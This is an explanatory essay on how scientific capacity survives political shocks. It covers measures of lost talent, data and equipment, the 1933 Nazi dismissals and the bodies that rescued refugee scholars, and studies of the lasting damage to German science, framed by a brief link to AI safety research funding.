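# How scientific capacity has survived political shocks, from 1933 to today, and what this implies for AI safety research

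## What scientific capacity is made of and how its loss is measured

Scientific capacity consists of the people, skills, data, equipment, institutions, funding and working relationships that let a field produce research. A political shock is a sudden government act or political event that removes or blocks part of that capacity. The best-known one began in 1933, when the Nazi government started dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. A recent one followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Scientists and their helpers have tried to limit the damage in many ways, such as moving abroad, finding money to stay where they were, and copying data before it was lost. A hedge is any arrangement that limits the loss, whether people made it in advance or improvised it afterwards.

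This history bears on AI safety research, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, which includes testing them, understanding how they work and shaping their behavior. Governments employ some of these researchers and fund others, and a government can stop doing either.

### The parts of scientific capacity

Economists who study war and science tend to divide scientific capacity into a few parts. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger trace the damage through the loss of people, the destruction of physical capital and the decline of international cooperation. Scientific capacity also includes money and institutions, because a government can stop research without harming scientists or buildings by ending a grant or withdrawing a permission.

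People can move to another country quickly if someone gives them a visa and a salary, but they also leave quickly when the salary stops. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research, pays many laboratories through a grant called the R01, which runs for four or five years and then needs renewal. Even when the NIH approves the renewal, the money sometimes arrives late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) looks only at approved renewals and uses tax records to compare staff in labs that waited more than 30 days for the money with staff in labs that did not wait. In labs with a single R01, a wait raised the chance that a staff member was no longer employed in the US by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, and the chance stayed higher for at least five years. One lab head told the researchers about a technician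 who had already started another job by the time the money came.

Some of what those people take with them exists nowhere else. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by working together and have not fully written down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it among physicists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. People who worked only from the published articles failed. They built something that looked like a laser but did not work, Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A*. One wire had to be short, so a heavy capacitor had to be held up on a metal frame, close to the electrode. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too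 long.

A later case shows how long such a gap can last. Physicists at Moscow State University had measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, which matters for gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, nobody in the West could get close to their figure. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, and in June 1999, after another week's visit, they got a comparable result. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, since Western physicists also doubted the Russian results and wondered whether the Russian crystals were special. Neither case shows how fast a group loses know-how after it stops working. Because know-how depends on the people who have it, the rate at which they leave is probably the best guide.

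Data, by contrast, are easy to copy and can be stored in any country, but they are lost quickly when left with their owners. Vines, Albert and colleagues (2013) requested the data behind 516 biology papers for *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age*. Among datasets whose fate was reported, all of those from 2011 still existed, compared with a third of those from 1991. The odds of survival, meaning the number of surviving datasets for each lost one, fell by 17% with each year of a paper's age. Some datasets had been on a stolen computer, while others were on disks their owners had no machine to read, or possibly in a parent's attic. *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018* reports that the chance of recovering a paper's material halves every 5.7 years.

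Public sharing slows this loss considerably. Briney (2024), in *Measuring data rot*, tested 2,166 links to data shared by researchers at the California Institute of Technology and estimated that about 2.6% disappear each year. Of the ordinary web addresses, 5.9% had failed, compared with 1.7% of permanent identifiers, which a repository can redirect when a file moves. Most of the links were only a few years old, so both percentages understate the loss to expect over longer periods. All these figures also describe loss through neglect, whereas a government can take a dataset offline deliberately.

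The harm from losing equipment depends mostly on whether scientists made it themselves. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines about a hundred fires, floods and similar accidents at research institutions, and compares 244 affected lab heads with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected lab heads published 16% less on average and had not recovered 20 years later. The lasting harm came from losing things that scientists had made themselves, such as specimens or genetically engineered animals. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for example, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again were set back for two years at most. Those in older laboratories tended to recover even from losing specialized material, often by changing topic, presumably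 because much of what they lost was already going out of date.

Institutions are hard to move for legal reasons. A university gets its right to award degrees, employ staff and hold grants from the state where it is based, and it has to win those rights again if it moves to another. If it stops operating in the meantime, it presumably loses its staff about as fast as they can find other jobs.

Money is the easiest part to replace, at least in principle, because one funder's dollars pay the same salaries as another's. The effects of losing it also appear soonest. Tham and colleagues found that gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of one to three months, so replacement funding that takes a year to raise may arrive after most of the damage is done. In labs with more than one R01, a late payment had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings.

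Collaborations can't be physically moved. They depend on travel, shared journals and a good deal of trust, all of which can be lost at once. After the First World War, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger show in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that the war and the boycott reduced both the flow of knowledge between countries and the output of basic science. Trust can return before a result is replicated. The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian sapphire figures after a few days in the Moscow laboratory, a year before they obtained a high reading themselves.

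### Kinds of shock and kinds of response

Political shocks differ in which of these parts they hit first. Dismissal or persecution drives people from their posts and may endanger their lives, as in Nazi Germany. A loss of money leaves scientists free to work but without pay, as after the Soviet collapse. A government or treaty partner can also take away legal standing or membership, as happened to Central European University in Hungary. When a collaboration is severed, as between Western and Russian institutions after 2022, each side may keep its staff and budget but lose its collaborators on the other. Real episodes combine these shocks, and one often leads to another. For example, scientists who lose their funding may emigrate, and emigrants lose their old collaborators.

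The responses fall into five groups, and each leaves something exposed.

- **Relocation** means moving researchers, a program or an institution to another jurisdiction. Tacit knowledge travels with the people, while self-built equipment and local contacts often stay behind.
- **Retention in place** means paying or protecting researchers so that they go on working where they are. It keeps a group together, within reach of the same government.
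- **Copying** puts data and documents where the government cannot delete them. It does nothing to produce next year's measurements.
- **A substitute funder** is a state, university, foundation or foreign government that pays for work a national government has stopped supporting. This helps little if the work has become illegal or the researchers are in prison.
- **Membership of a program that spans countries** spreads the dependence on any one government. The main example is association, the status by which a country outside the European Union pays into an EU research program and competes in it on nearly equal terms. Politicians can end that too.

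### What counts as survival

A physicist who escapes arrest and spends the next thirty years teaching school abroad has survived, but physics has still lost a researcher. Accounts of rescue programs often don't distinguish between saving a scientist's life and saving their research career. They also tend to conflate a scientist continuing to do research with a field maintaining its output, though either can happen without the other.

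The NIH delays damaged scientists' careers without putting anyone in danger. The people they pushed out of US employment were 90% less likely to publish in a given year, though about half of them seem simply to have left the country. A field's output can also recover when some of its scientists lose support. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. According to a study reviewed in *Science Without Borders* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025), American output fell by 35–40% at first, but the decline faded after 2003, partly because elite institutions kept going and American scientists worked with foreign partners. The recovery may not have come from the people who lost their funding in 2001.

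Counting papers can also mislead, because a group can publish from old data for years after it has lost the ability to collect more. Bozeman, Dietz and Gaughan (2001), in *Scientific and technical human capital*, argue for judging research programs less by immediate products and more by scientists' careers and continuing ability to contribute. These are closer to what a hedge is supposed to protect, but they take much longer to observe.

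A country that receives a scientist can also gain when science as a whole does not. If a chemist who wrote four papers a year in one country moves and keeps writing four a year, the new country gains four papers a year and the world gains none. The world may gain if migration makes scientists more productive. Ganguli and MacGarvie cite a finding that medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, were up to six times more productive if they moved to the United States than equally talented peers who stayed at home. The world may also lose if migrants displace other scientists, as Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States displaced some American ones. Ganguli and MacGarvie read the historical record as showing that receiving countries tended to gain while sending countries suffered long declines. Whether science as a whole gained depends on the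 size of those gains and losses, so researchers cannot determine it by studying only the receiving country.

### How researchers estimate a loss

Scientists often leave research even when there is no political shock. Technology Networks' *Almost 50% of Scientists Are Leaving Academia Within 10 Years* describes a study by Kwiek and Szymula, which found that about 58% of the scientists in its 2010 cohort had stopped publishing within nine years. So if half of the scientists supported by a rescue program are still publishing a decade later, the program may have had a large effect or none. The methods below are ways of estimating what would have happened without it.

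**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose that a department loses staff to a purge and its output falls from 100 papers a year to 70. A similar department that the purge spared goes from 100 to 95 over the same period. The affected department would probably have lost 5 papers anyway, so the estimated effect is

(70 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −25,

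a loss of 25 papers rather than 30. This relies on the assumption of parallel trends, that without the purge both departments would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly. What researchers can do is check whether the groups moved together beforehand, and whether an effect turns up where none should. Baruffaldi and Gaessler looked at scientists in the same departments whose own labs escaped the accidents, and found almost no change in their output.

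This method can overstate the loss when dismissed scholars move to the department used for comparison. Suppose that the spared department hired some of them, and they wrote 10 of its 95 papers. Without them it would have fallen to 85, and relative to that trend the purge reduced the first department's output by only 15 papers.

**Instrumental variables** help when people choose their own treatment. Scientists who emigrate may be more able or better connected than those who stay, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of moving with the effects of ability and connections. An instrument is an outside source of variation that changes who moves, or where, and affects the result only through that change. Ganguli and MacGarvie describe an Australian study of whether foreign graduates raise the number of patent applications in a region. Because graduates may choose regions that are already booming,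 the study used where immigrants had settled in 1966 as its instrument. Those settlement patterns help predict where later immigrants go and cannot have been caused by a boom decades later. But if the old immigrant regions differ in something else that leads to patents, the estimate is wrong, and researchers usually cannot detect this from the data alone.

**Regression discontinuity** compares people just above and just below a cutoff. If a funder pays everyone who scores above 90 points, the applicants at 89 and 91 are probably much alike, so a later gap between them is probably due to the money. One such study of the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which pay researchers to work in another country, found that winners near the cutoff published no more on average than those who just missed it, although winners who went outside Europe did gain. This result applies only to applicants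 near the cutoff. The strongest applicants might have gained more, or might have done equally well without the fellowship.

Researchers report many results in **standard deviations**, which measure how widely numbers spread around their average. If departments average 100 papers a year and about two thirds of departments publish between 80 and 120, the standard deviation is roughly 20, and a loss of 0.2 standard deviations is 4 papers a year. The unit also lets researchers compare different kinds of shocks, as Waldinger (2016) does in *Bombs, brains, and science* for the dismissal of scientists and the bombing of their buildings.

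Famous survivors are poor evidence for any of this. A list of refugees who went on to win Nobel Prizes leaves out everyone who gave up research in the first year of exile, so it cannot show how common that was. Finding out requires the names of everyone who lost a post, including those unknown abroad. Famous scientists are also unrepresentative because established researchers are easier to place. In the NIH study, nearly all of the faculty members who dropped out of US employment kept publishing at about their old rate, while 96% of the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who dropped out published less.

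## 1933–1945: finding posts for scholars dismissed in Nazi Germany

Researchers know the names of nearly all the scholars dismissed from German universities, at least the Jewish ones. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,370 academics of Jewish origin, including obscure ones, who lost their posts, and establishes where 97% of them were in 1933, 1935, 1939 and 1945. Researchers can therefore compare those who escaped with those who did not.

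### The law of April 7, 1933

German professors were civil servants, so the government could remove them with a single law. On April 7, 1933, about two months after Hitler took office, it issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. The law covered political opponents as well as Jews, and its third paragraph forced anyone "not of Aryan descent" into retirement, including baptized Christians with only one Jewish grandparent.

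Jewish officials could stay if they had been in service since August 1, 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The authorities applied these exemptions so strictly that a military doctor who had worked in a field hospital did not count as having fought. The physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate, could have kept his post but resigned in protest ten days after the law passed. Most others who were exempt lost their posts after the Nuremberg racial laws of September 1935. By 1939 around 20% of all German academics had lost their positions, including almost all the Jewish ones.

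Exemptions also delayed emigration. Academics who lost their posts in 1933 or 1934 were about 28 percentage points more likely to have left Germany by January 1935 than comparable colleagues with an exemption. The government did not formally forbid emigration in the 1930s, but it used a special tax to confiscate Jewish emigrants' property. A scholar who wanted to leave therefore needed a paid post abroad, and usually a visa that depended on having one.

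### How the rescue bodies worked

William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, was in Vienna in the spring of 1933 when a colleague brought in a newspaper listing dismissed professors. By May, he and other prominent academics had founded the Academic Assistance Council. The council had raised nearly £10,000 by August, mostly from British academics, according to *Our History*, published by its present-day successor, Cara. Its public appeal avoided criticizing the German government and stressed that many victims had no Jewish connection, partly because the founders feared stirring up antisemitism in Britain.

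*Reason for Dismissal? — Jewish Faith* (Loewenau, 2017) describes how the council dealt with neurologists and psychiatrists. These scholars sent it references, a list of publications and a four-page questionnaire about their income, languages, family and the parts of the world they would refuse to go to. The council paid £250 a year to scholars with families and £182 to single ones, so its first £10,000 would have kept about 40 families for a year. It intended the grants to support scholars until they found a temporary place at a university, and Beveridge hoped the crisis in Germany would soon be over.

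In 1936 the council became a permanent body, the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning. It had by then placed more than 300 scholars, according to the Botstiber Institute's *Walter Kotschnig and the German Refugee Scholar Crisis, 1933-36*. By the outbreak of war it had raised £100,000 and helped at least 900, according to Cox, who wrote a history of the council for the London School of Economics. That averages about £110 each, less than half a year's stipend for a family, so many of them presumably got advice and introductions rather than a salary. The council also helped move a whole institution, the Warburg Institute's art library, from Hamburg to London with six of its staff.

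The dismissed scholars organized too. In 1933, Philipp Schwartz, a German pathologist, founded the Notgemeinschaft Deutscher Wissenschaftler im Ausland (Emergency Association of German Scientists Abroad) in Zurich. Its biggest success was in Turkey, where the government was setting up a new university in Istanbul and needed professors in many subjects at once. Becker and colleagues count 51 Jewish academics from Germany who worked at Istanbul at some point between 1934 and 1945. Only Cambridge had more, with 57. Istanbul hired little-known scholars as well as famous ones. In January 1945, only 36 of the academics were living in Turkey.

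The London society took over the Notgemeinschaft's staff and archives around 1936. The 125-page *List of Displaced German Scholars*, published in London in 1936, contained 1,639 names from 60 disciplines. It served as a catalog for universities that might want to hire them, and later became the main source for the census by Becker and colleagues.

In New York, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars gave grants to universities that agreed to employ a refugee. An executive committee chose the scholars. The Emergency Committee's files, now at the New York Public Library, contain recommendations, interview reports, and American officials' opinions of each candidate's teaching and personality. In 1938 the committee extended its work to other countries and replaced "German" in its name with "Foreign". A separate committee helped physicians and medical scientists with $92,500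 from a local foundation (New York Public Library, 2011).

Much of the American money came from the Rockefeller Foundation, which had funded much of European science in the 1920s. It typically covered half of a refugee's salary if a university paid the rest. By the end of 1936 it had spent $532,181 on 151 scholars, or about $3,500 each, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Exiled Scholars in 11 Countries Aided by Rockefeller Foundation*. By 1945 it had spent nearly $1.5 million on 303 scholars.

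The foundation often preferred to support refugees in Europe, where it had investments to protect. It paid the statistician Emil Gumbel to work in Lyon and the historian of mathematics Otto Neugebauer to work in Copenhagen, but both had to move again. Otto Meyerhof, a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist who had gone from Germany to Paris in 1938, also had to move again. After France fell, he and his wife crossed the Pyrenees on foot. Moving to a neighboring country was cheaper and kept scholars closer to their old colleagues, but it protected them only until the German army arrived.

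In the summer of 1940, the Rockefeller Foundation's officers argued over whether to start a second program, for scholars in the path of the German army. One of them, Thomas Appleget, foresaw confusion between "the hardboiled desire to save intellect and the humanitarian desire to save lives." The foundation went ahead, choosing scholars who were outstanding in their field, still in their productive years, and assured of a teaching post for at least two years. Of the 89 who received grants, 52 reached the United States, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Six spent part of their travel money but never got out of Europe, and the foundation canceled the other 31 grants because the scholar could not leave or declined. The money came too late for many of these scholars, who had only months to get out, whereas those dismissed in 1933 had six years before the war to find a post.

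Alvin Johnson, director of the New School for Social Research in New York, created a University in Exile there, partly with Rockefeller Foundation money. By 1940 the New School had fifty displaced scholars on its faculty and had placed others elsewhere. The foundation's president, Max Mason, liked the arrangement because it dealt with refugees outside the ordinary American universities. This made it useful to scholars whom those universities did not want, though often only for a while. Gumbel, who reached New York in 1940, lost his place when his appointment ran out, and in 1950 he was out of work.

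### Whom they turned away

About 6,000 displaced scholars and professionals appealed to the Emergency Committee, and it gave grants to 335 of them, fewer than 6%. The British society heard from nearly a hundred mathematicians, and about one in four found temporary or permanent academic work in Britain. The others may have found posts elsewhere, because people applied to several bodies at once and had friends abroad. *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Mathematical Emigration between World Wars* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2015) gives the Rockefeller Foundation's own count of 131 mathematical scholars who came to the United States from Central Europe, 28 of whom had its grants. American mathematicians placed many of the rest by lobbying their own universities.

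Much of the reluctance came from the job market. More than 2,000 American professors, almost 10% of the total, lost their jobs between 1930 and 1933, according to Epstein's *Refugee Scholars*. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Emergency Committee therefore usually required refugees to be between 30 and 60, so that they wouldn't compete with young Americans but could still work for some years. Of the 21 mathematicians whom Siegmund-Schultze could identify as Rockefeller grantees, only three fell outside that range. The foundation refused Laurent Schwartz, a brilliant student who had not finished his doctorate, and he survived in occupied France under a false name. It also declined at first to help the 75-year-old Jacques Hadamard, one of the leading French mathematicians, whose case its officer described as "personal charity." Hadamard entered the United States through the New School.

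The same worry influenced the choice of fields. Social scientists and humanists were less likely to take a young American's job, and the foundation spent 37% of its refugee money on the social sciences and 24% on the natural sciences. In Britain, doctors had the most trouble. The British Medical Association lobbied against them, and the government limited Austrian doctors to fifty a year. Doctors who got in had to requalify before they could practice, which took two years in England and one in Scotland.

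Laurel Leff, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, studied the refusals for her book *Well Worth Saving*. She told Inside Higher Ed that some American universities would not hire Jews at all, and that many departments would accept only one. Hamilton College would consider only "Aryans," and Dartmouth would take a refugee who was not "too Jewish." Communists and fascists were also unwelcome. James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought that an influx of merely good Jewish scientists would do a lot of harm, but he was willing to consider the very best. Leff was able to document these preferences because universities discussed them openly in letters to people trying to place refugees.

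Visa rules narrowed the choice further. American law let in any number of foreign professors outside the national quotas, but the State Department required them to have taught continuously for the previous two years and to have a university post waiting. Someone who lost a post in 1933 and had not found another was ineligible by 1935. Officials also excluded researchers and librarians who did not teach in a classroom. From 1933 to 1941 only 944 professors entered this way, with 451 wives and 348 children, according to Moment's *When the Ivory Tower Closed Its Gates*. Other academics came under the ordinary quotas, but nobody recorded how many.

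Leff's book follows eight scholars who were still in Europe at the end of the 1930s, none of them famous. One was Hedwig Kohn, a physicist from Breslau who was stranded in Sweden in 1940. A friend at Princeton alerted the American Association of University Women, which wrote to the presidents of seven colleges asking whether they would hire her. Only one of the eight scholars obtained both a teaching offer and a visa outside the quotas, as The Nation's *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy* recounts.

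It is harder to tell whether the committees themselves discriminated against women. A team at Northeastern traced 80 women scientists and mathematicians who sought the Emergency Committee's help. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the committee supported four of them, or 5%, which is close to the rate for all applicants. Much of the women's disadvantage came from earlier discrimination by European universities. Two of the women in Leff's book, the zoologist Leonore Brecher and the physicist Marie Anna Schirmann, held only junior posts because their universities had denied them, as women, the qualification needed for a permanent one, and their low rank then counted against them abroad.

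It can be hard to say why a rescue failed, as with the French historian Marc Bloch. When Dartmouth wanted an economic historian in 1940, the Rockefeller Foundation noted that Bloch was a scholar of the first rank but "more obviously Jewish" than the college would accept. That October the foundation nevertheless offered him a place in its emergency program, and by the following April he had American visas for himself, his wife and four of their six children. A new French law then prevented his two eldest sons from leaving. He would not go without them, and the Gestapo shot him in 1944.

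### The colleague who had already left

Richard Courant, a leading mathematician at Göttingen, left Germany in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. Dozens of people were soon writing to him for help. He found the younger mathematician Fritz John a temporary position at Cambridge and then a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York. Becker and colleagues studied how much such contacts mattered across all fields. They define early émigrés as academics who had left Germany by January 1, 1935. They count how many early émigrés had worked in the same subject and city as each person in their census between 1929 and 1933, and find an average of 11.

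A simple comparison could mislead, because somebody who had worked in several departments would know more early émigrés and might also be more employable. Becker and colleagues therefore adjust for each person's history of jobs by city and subject, which leaves only differences due to when people arrived and left. For instance, Stefan Cohn-Vossen moved from Göttingen to Cologne in 1930 and later became an early émigré. Mathematicians who joined Göttingen before he left had one more useful contact than those who arrived afterwards.

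They then use the exemptions in the 1933 law to build an instrumental variable, the number of a person's former colleagues who lost their posts in 1933 or 1934. Whether a colleague had fought at the front in 1916 probably had little to do with how employable anyone else was in 1935. But it affected who left early, since each additional early dismissal among a person's colleagues was associated with about 0.6 more early émigrés.

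The instrument is valid only if colleagues' dismissals had no other effect on a person's decision to leave. Seeing colleagues lose their jobs could also have frightened people into leaving. Becker and colleagues reply that everyone already knew of the danger, because the law was national news and newspapers printed new lists of suspensions almost daily. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, since a colleague's dismissal may have been more alarming than one reported in the newspaper. As a further check, they assigned people to false subjects 1,000 times while keeping their real moves between cities, and none of the resulting estimates was as large as the one based on their real subjects.

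Ten more ties to early émigrés raised a scholar's chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5 percentage points, about as much as having worked abroad before 1933. The effect was the same for emigration by 1945. Each extra tie therefore added about half a point on average, so most early émigrés presumably helped less than Courant did. The ties made almost no difference to people who were already abroad by January 1935. For those still in Germany at that date, ten more ties added nearly 14 points, which makes sense if émigrés could help only after they had settled somewhere. Becker and colleagues treat this larger figure with caution because people did not leave early at random.

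Early émigrés also drew others to the places they had gone. Ten more ties to colleagues in the United States or Britain were associated with a 43-percentage-point higher chance of emigrating to one of those countries, while ten more ties to colleagues elsewhere were associated with a 36-point lower chance. These estimates do not use the instrument, because the date of a dismissal helps to predict whether someone left but not where they went. Still, they are the best evidence against the idea that fear explains the main result, since fear alone would not explain why people went to the same country as their old colleagues. Two academics who had been colleagues in Germany had a 5% chance of later working in the same foreign city and subject, compared with 0.3% for two who had not.

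The effect of professional ties weakened quickly after colleagues parted. Ten more early émigrés among a scholar's current colleagues in January 1933 added 9.7 points, while ten more among former colleagues added only 5, although the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Relatives who had left early helped somewhat less than colleagues did. Early emigrants from the wider Jewish community in the same city made no difference to academics.

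A scholar's field mattered more than any of this. Ten more ties added 14.8 points in the humanities and social sciences but only 3.5 in the natural sciences and medicine. Foreign scientists already read German journals and could judge a German chemist from the published work. Historians and legal scholars had usually written books in German for German readers, so a foreign university needed someone to vouch for them. The early émigrés seem to have been fairly honest about the scholars they knew. Their presence did little for academics whose reputations later declined, which suggests that they passed on unfavorable opinions as well as favorable ones. The evidence for that is weaker, since a scholar's later reputation could depend on having escaped.

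### Surviving and keeping a career

Becker and colleagues also found that 94% of the Jewish academics escaped the Holocaust. By January 1945, 81% had emigrated, compared with 51% of German Jews in general. The Nazis murdered most of the remaining 6% or drove them to their deaths, and a few survived the camps. The 94% includes everyone else, whether or not they ever worked in a university again. Some of them died of cancer or a heart attack in Germany, and a handful lived through the war there.

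The best count of jobs is much lower. According to a Rockefeller report summarized by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, 835 of the 1,639 displaced scholars, Jewish and non-Jewish, had found positions abroad by the end of 1936. Only 432, about 26% of all the displaced scholars, had positions that appeared to be permanent. The final share was probably higher, since scholars kept finding posts for years afterwards. But a post did not guarantee time for research. The mathematician André Weil, who reached New York in 1941, complained that American colleges had overburdened him with teaching.

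Other refugees got out without a post. Women were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable men to have emigrated by 1945, but Loewenau found that a number of doctors, particularly women, had entered Britain as domestic servants or nursing aides. Max Schacherl, a Viennese neurologist in his sixties, came to London with his own money after the society turned him down. In 1942 he was assisting another doctor for a share of any fees and had hardly seen a patient.

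Even scholars with good positions could lose them. In the summer of 1940 the British government interned thousands of German and Austrian refugees as possible spies, among them Erwin Stengel, a psychiatrist who was doing research at a hospital in Bristol. The society could get people released if their work was of national importance. The hospital's superintendent praised Stengel's research but would not call it nationally important, and Stengel was interned for about four months. By November the society's secretary, Esther Simpson, was writing that very many of its released scientists were having trouble getting their posts back.

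## 1933–1970: what the dismissals did to German and American science

The dismissals also harmed people who kept their places in Germany. In 1934 the Nazi education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked the mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was getting on at Göttingen without its Jews. "There is really none any more," Hilbert answered. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians within two years and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while the universities of Hamburg and Munich lost none. Because the losses were so uneven, researchers can compare departments that the purge hit with departments that it spared. The economist Fabian Waldinger has made most of these comparisons.

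### Students and colleagues who stayed

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied how much the quality of professors had mattered to their doctoral students. He followed all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, some of them into the 1980s. Because good students choose good departments, he used the dismissals as an instrumental variable. They changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to the students.

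He scored each professor by counting the citations to papers they had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, then dividing by eight, the number of years. A professor with two papers, cited 10 times and 6 times, scores 2. A department's quality is the average score of the professors still working there. The 41 mathematicians who lost their posts in 1933 and 1934 made up 18% of the profession but accounted for 47% of its citations. Even so, the average did not fall in every department. Kiel's rose after it lost two of its five mathematicians, because those two had scored below the others.

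Universities were slow to replace the dismissed professors. The law had put many of them into early retirement, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary.

A fall of one standard deviation in faculty quality lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. It lowered the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points, from an average of 19%, and reduced career citations by 6.3, from an average of 11. The students who suffered these large losses had not been dismissed themselves, and most were not Jewish.

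The data cover only students who finished, not those who gave up when a supervisor left, so the full damage was probably greater. Waldinger estimates that about four Jewish students a year dropped out of German mathematics, and excluding the remaining Jewish students does not change the results. It is harder to say exactly what the students lost. Someone working with Richard Courant lost both a teacher and a well-known mathematician who could recommend them. The rescue bodies in London and New York existed to help scholars who had lost their posts, not students still enrolled at Göttingen.

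Professors depended much less on the colleagues in their department. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities who lost colleagues with those who did not, from 1925 to 1938. He found no sign that losing colleagues, even outstanding ones, reduced a scientist's output. In a 2009 version of the paper, he also looked at losses within a scientist's own specialty. A theoretical physicist whose department had lost its other theoretical physicists did no worse than one whose department was intact.

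Losing a coauthor, often someone at another university, did reduce output. The 2009 version reports a drop of about 13% for physicists and 16.5% for chemists who lost a coauthor of average quality. (Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers to study.) Part of the drop came from joint papers the pair could no longer write. But in a still earlier version, Waldinger found that scientists who lost a very good coauthor also published less outside that collaboration. Scientists showed no loss if they had not written anything with the dismissed coauthor in the four years before the dismissal.

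Waldinger compares this with a study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang of present-day life scientists whose coauthors had died. Their output fell by 5–10%, a little less than in Germany, and old collaborators suffered about as much as recent ones. Both studies found that losing a good coauthor does harm, but they differ on how long the tie lasts.

The dismissals created vacancies, which could have hidden the harm from losing local colleagues. A junior physicist who saw three chairs open up in 1933 had a reason to publish more. Waldinger checked for this and found that the dismissals were unrelated to changes in incentives, and that changes in funding were unlikely to explain his finding on local colleagues. A more serious limit of the study is that the data stop in 1938, before the war, and cover only about five years after the purge.

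An early summary of *Peer Effects in Science* offers an explanation for the difference between students and professors. Young researchers depend on their department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it, while established researchers rely on such a network. If that is right, a government could seriously harm established scientists without dismissing anyone, by cutting them off from their coauthors.

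### Losing scientists and losing buildings

Five years is too short to see whether a department recovers. Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* follows departments until 1980 and compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of German cities in the Second World War. According to a 2012 draft by Waldinger, the data cover 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at 35 German and Austrian universities, at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. A department's output is the number of papers its members published in leading journals in the five years around each date, measured in standard deviations within each subject.

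Bombing makes a useful comparison because it was close to random at the level of a single department. No Allied directive listed universities as targets, and bombers could not aim precisely enough to single out a chemistry building. A raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in October 1941 also hit 25 other cities, some hundreds of kilometers away. Waldinger measured the damage mostly from reports in university archives. Departments had often written these reports to get money and materials for rebuilding, so they had a reason to exaggerate. If they did, the true effect of losing a given share of a building is larger than his estimate.

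The purge was just as uneven within universities. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians, almost 10% of its chemists and none of its physicists. Waldinger estimates the effects of both shocks together, with an equation that comes to this:

output(d, t) = a(d) + b(t) + h(t) × dismissals(d) + p(t) × destruction(d) + e(d, t)

Here d is a department and t is one of the seven dates. The term a(d) is a constant for each department and accounts for some departments always being better than others. The term b(t) is the same for all departments at a given date and accounts for anything that affected all of them, such as the war. Dismissals(d) is the number of scientists the department lost between 1933 and 1940, and destruction(d) is the percentage of its buildings that bombs destroyed. The term e(d, t) is whatever remains unexplained.

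h(t) and p(t) are the interesting parts because each has a separate value for every date. If h for 1970 is −0.2, a department that lost three scientists in the 1930s was 0.6 standard deviations further behind the spared departments in 1970 than in 1931. If such departments had recovered by then, h for 1970 would be about zero. This is difference-in-differences again, with many departments and several later dates.

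In the published version, Waldinger finds that losing 10% of a department's scientists caused a lasting drop in output of 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings caused a temporary drop of 0.05. An average department had about ten scientists in 1931, so a 10% loss was about one person. According to the draft, the departments that had lost people were still behind in 1980, when almost nobody who had worked there in 1933 can still have held a post. The bombed departments had caught up by 1961. There is weak evidence that they were slightly ahead by 1970, perhaps because they had newer buildings.

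Much of the rebuilding was cheap and ordinary. Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover required students to do up to 1,000 hours of construction work, and most universities had finished rebuilding by the end of the 1950s. This fits Baruffaldi and Gaessler's finding that scientists soon recover from losing things they can buy again. Some German professors must also have lost specimens and other material they had produced themselves, but a department, unlike an individual scientist, can hire someone new with a different project.

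Losing a leading scientist did far more harm. In the draft, losing someone in the top 5% cut a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for an average loss. Even outstanding scientists did not make their colleagues more productive, but Waldinger argues that they mattered for recruitment. Some affected departments stayed smaller, which explains part of the long decline, but the main reason was that they hired weaker people afterwards, especially where they had lost someone very good. A young physicist had less reason to go to Göttingen once Max Born and James Franck had left. Professors also help choose new professors, so one round of weaker appointments presumably led to another.

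*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, by Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, found similar harm in business. Large German companies that lost their Jewish managers had persistently lower share prices, dividends and returns. Losing managers with connections to other firms was especially damaging.

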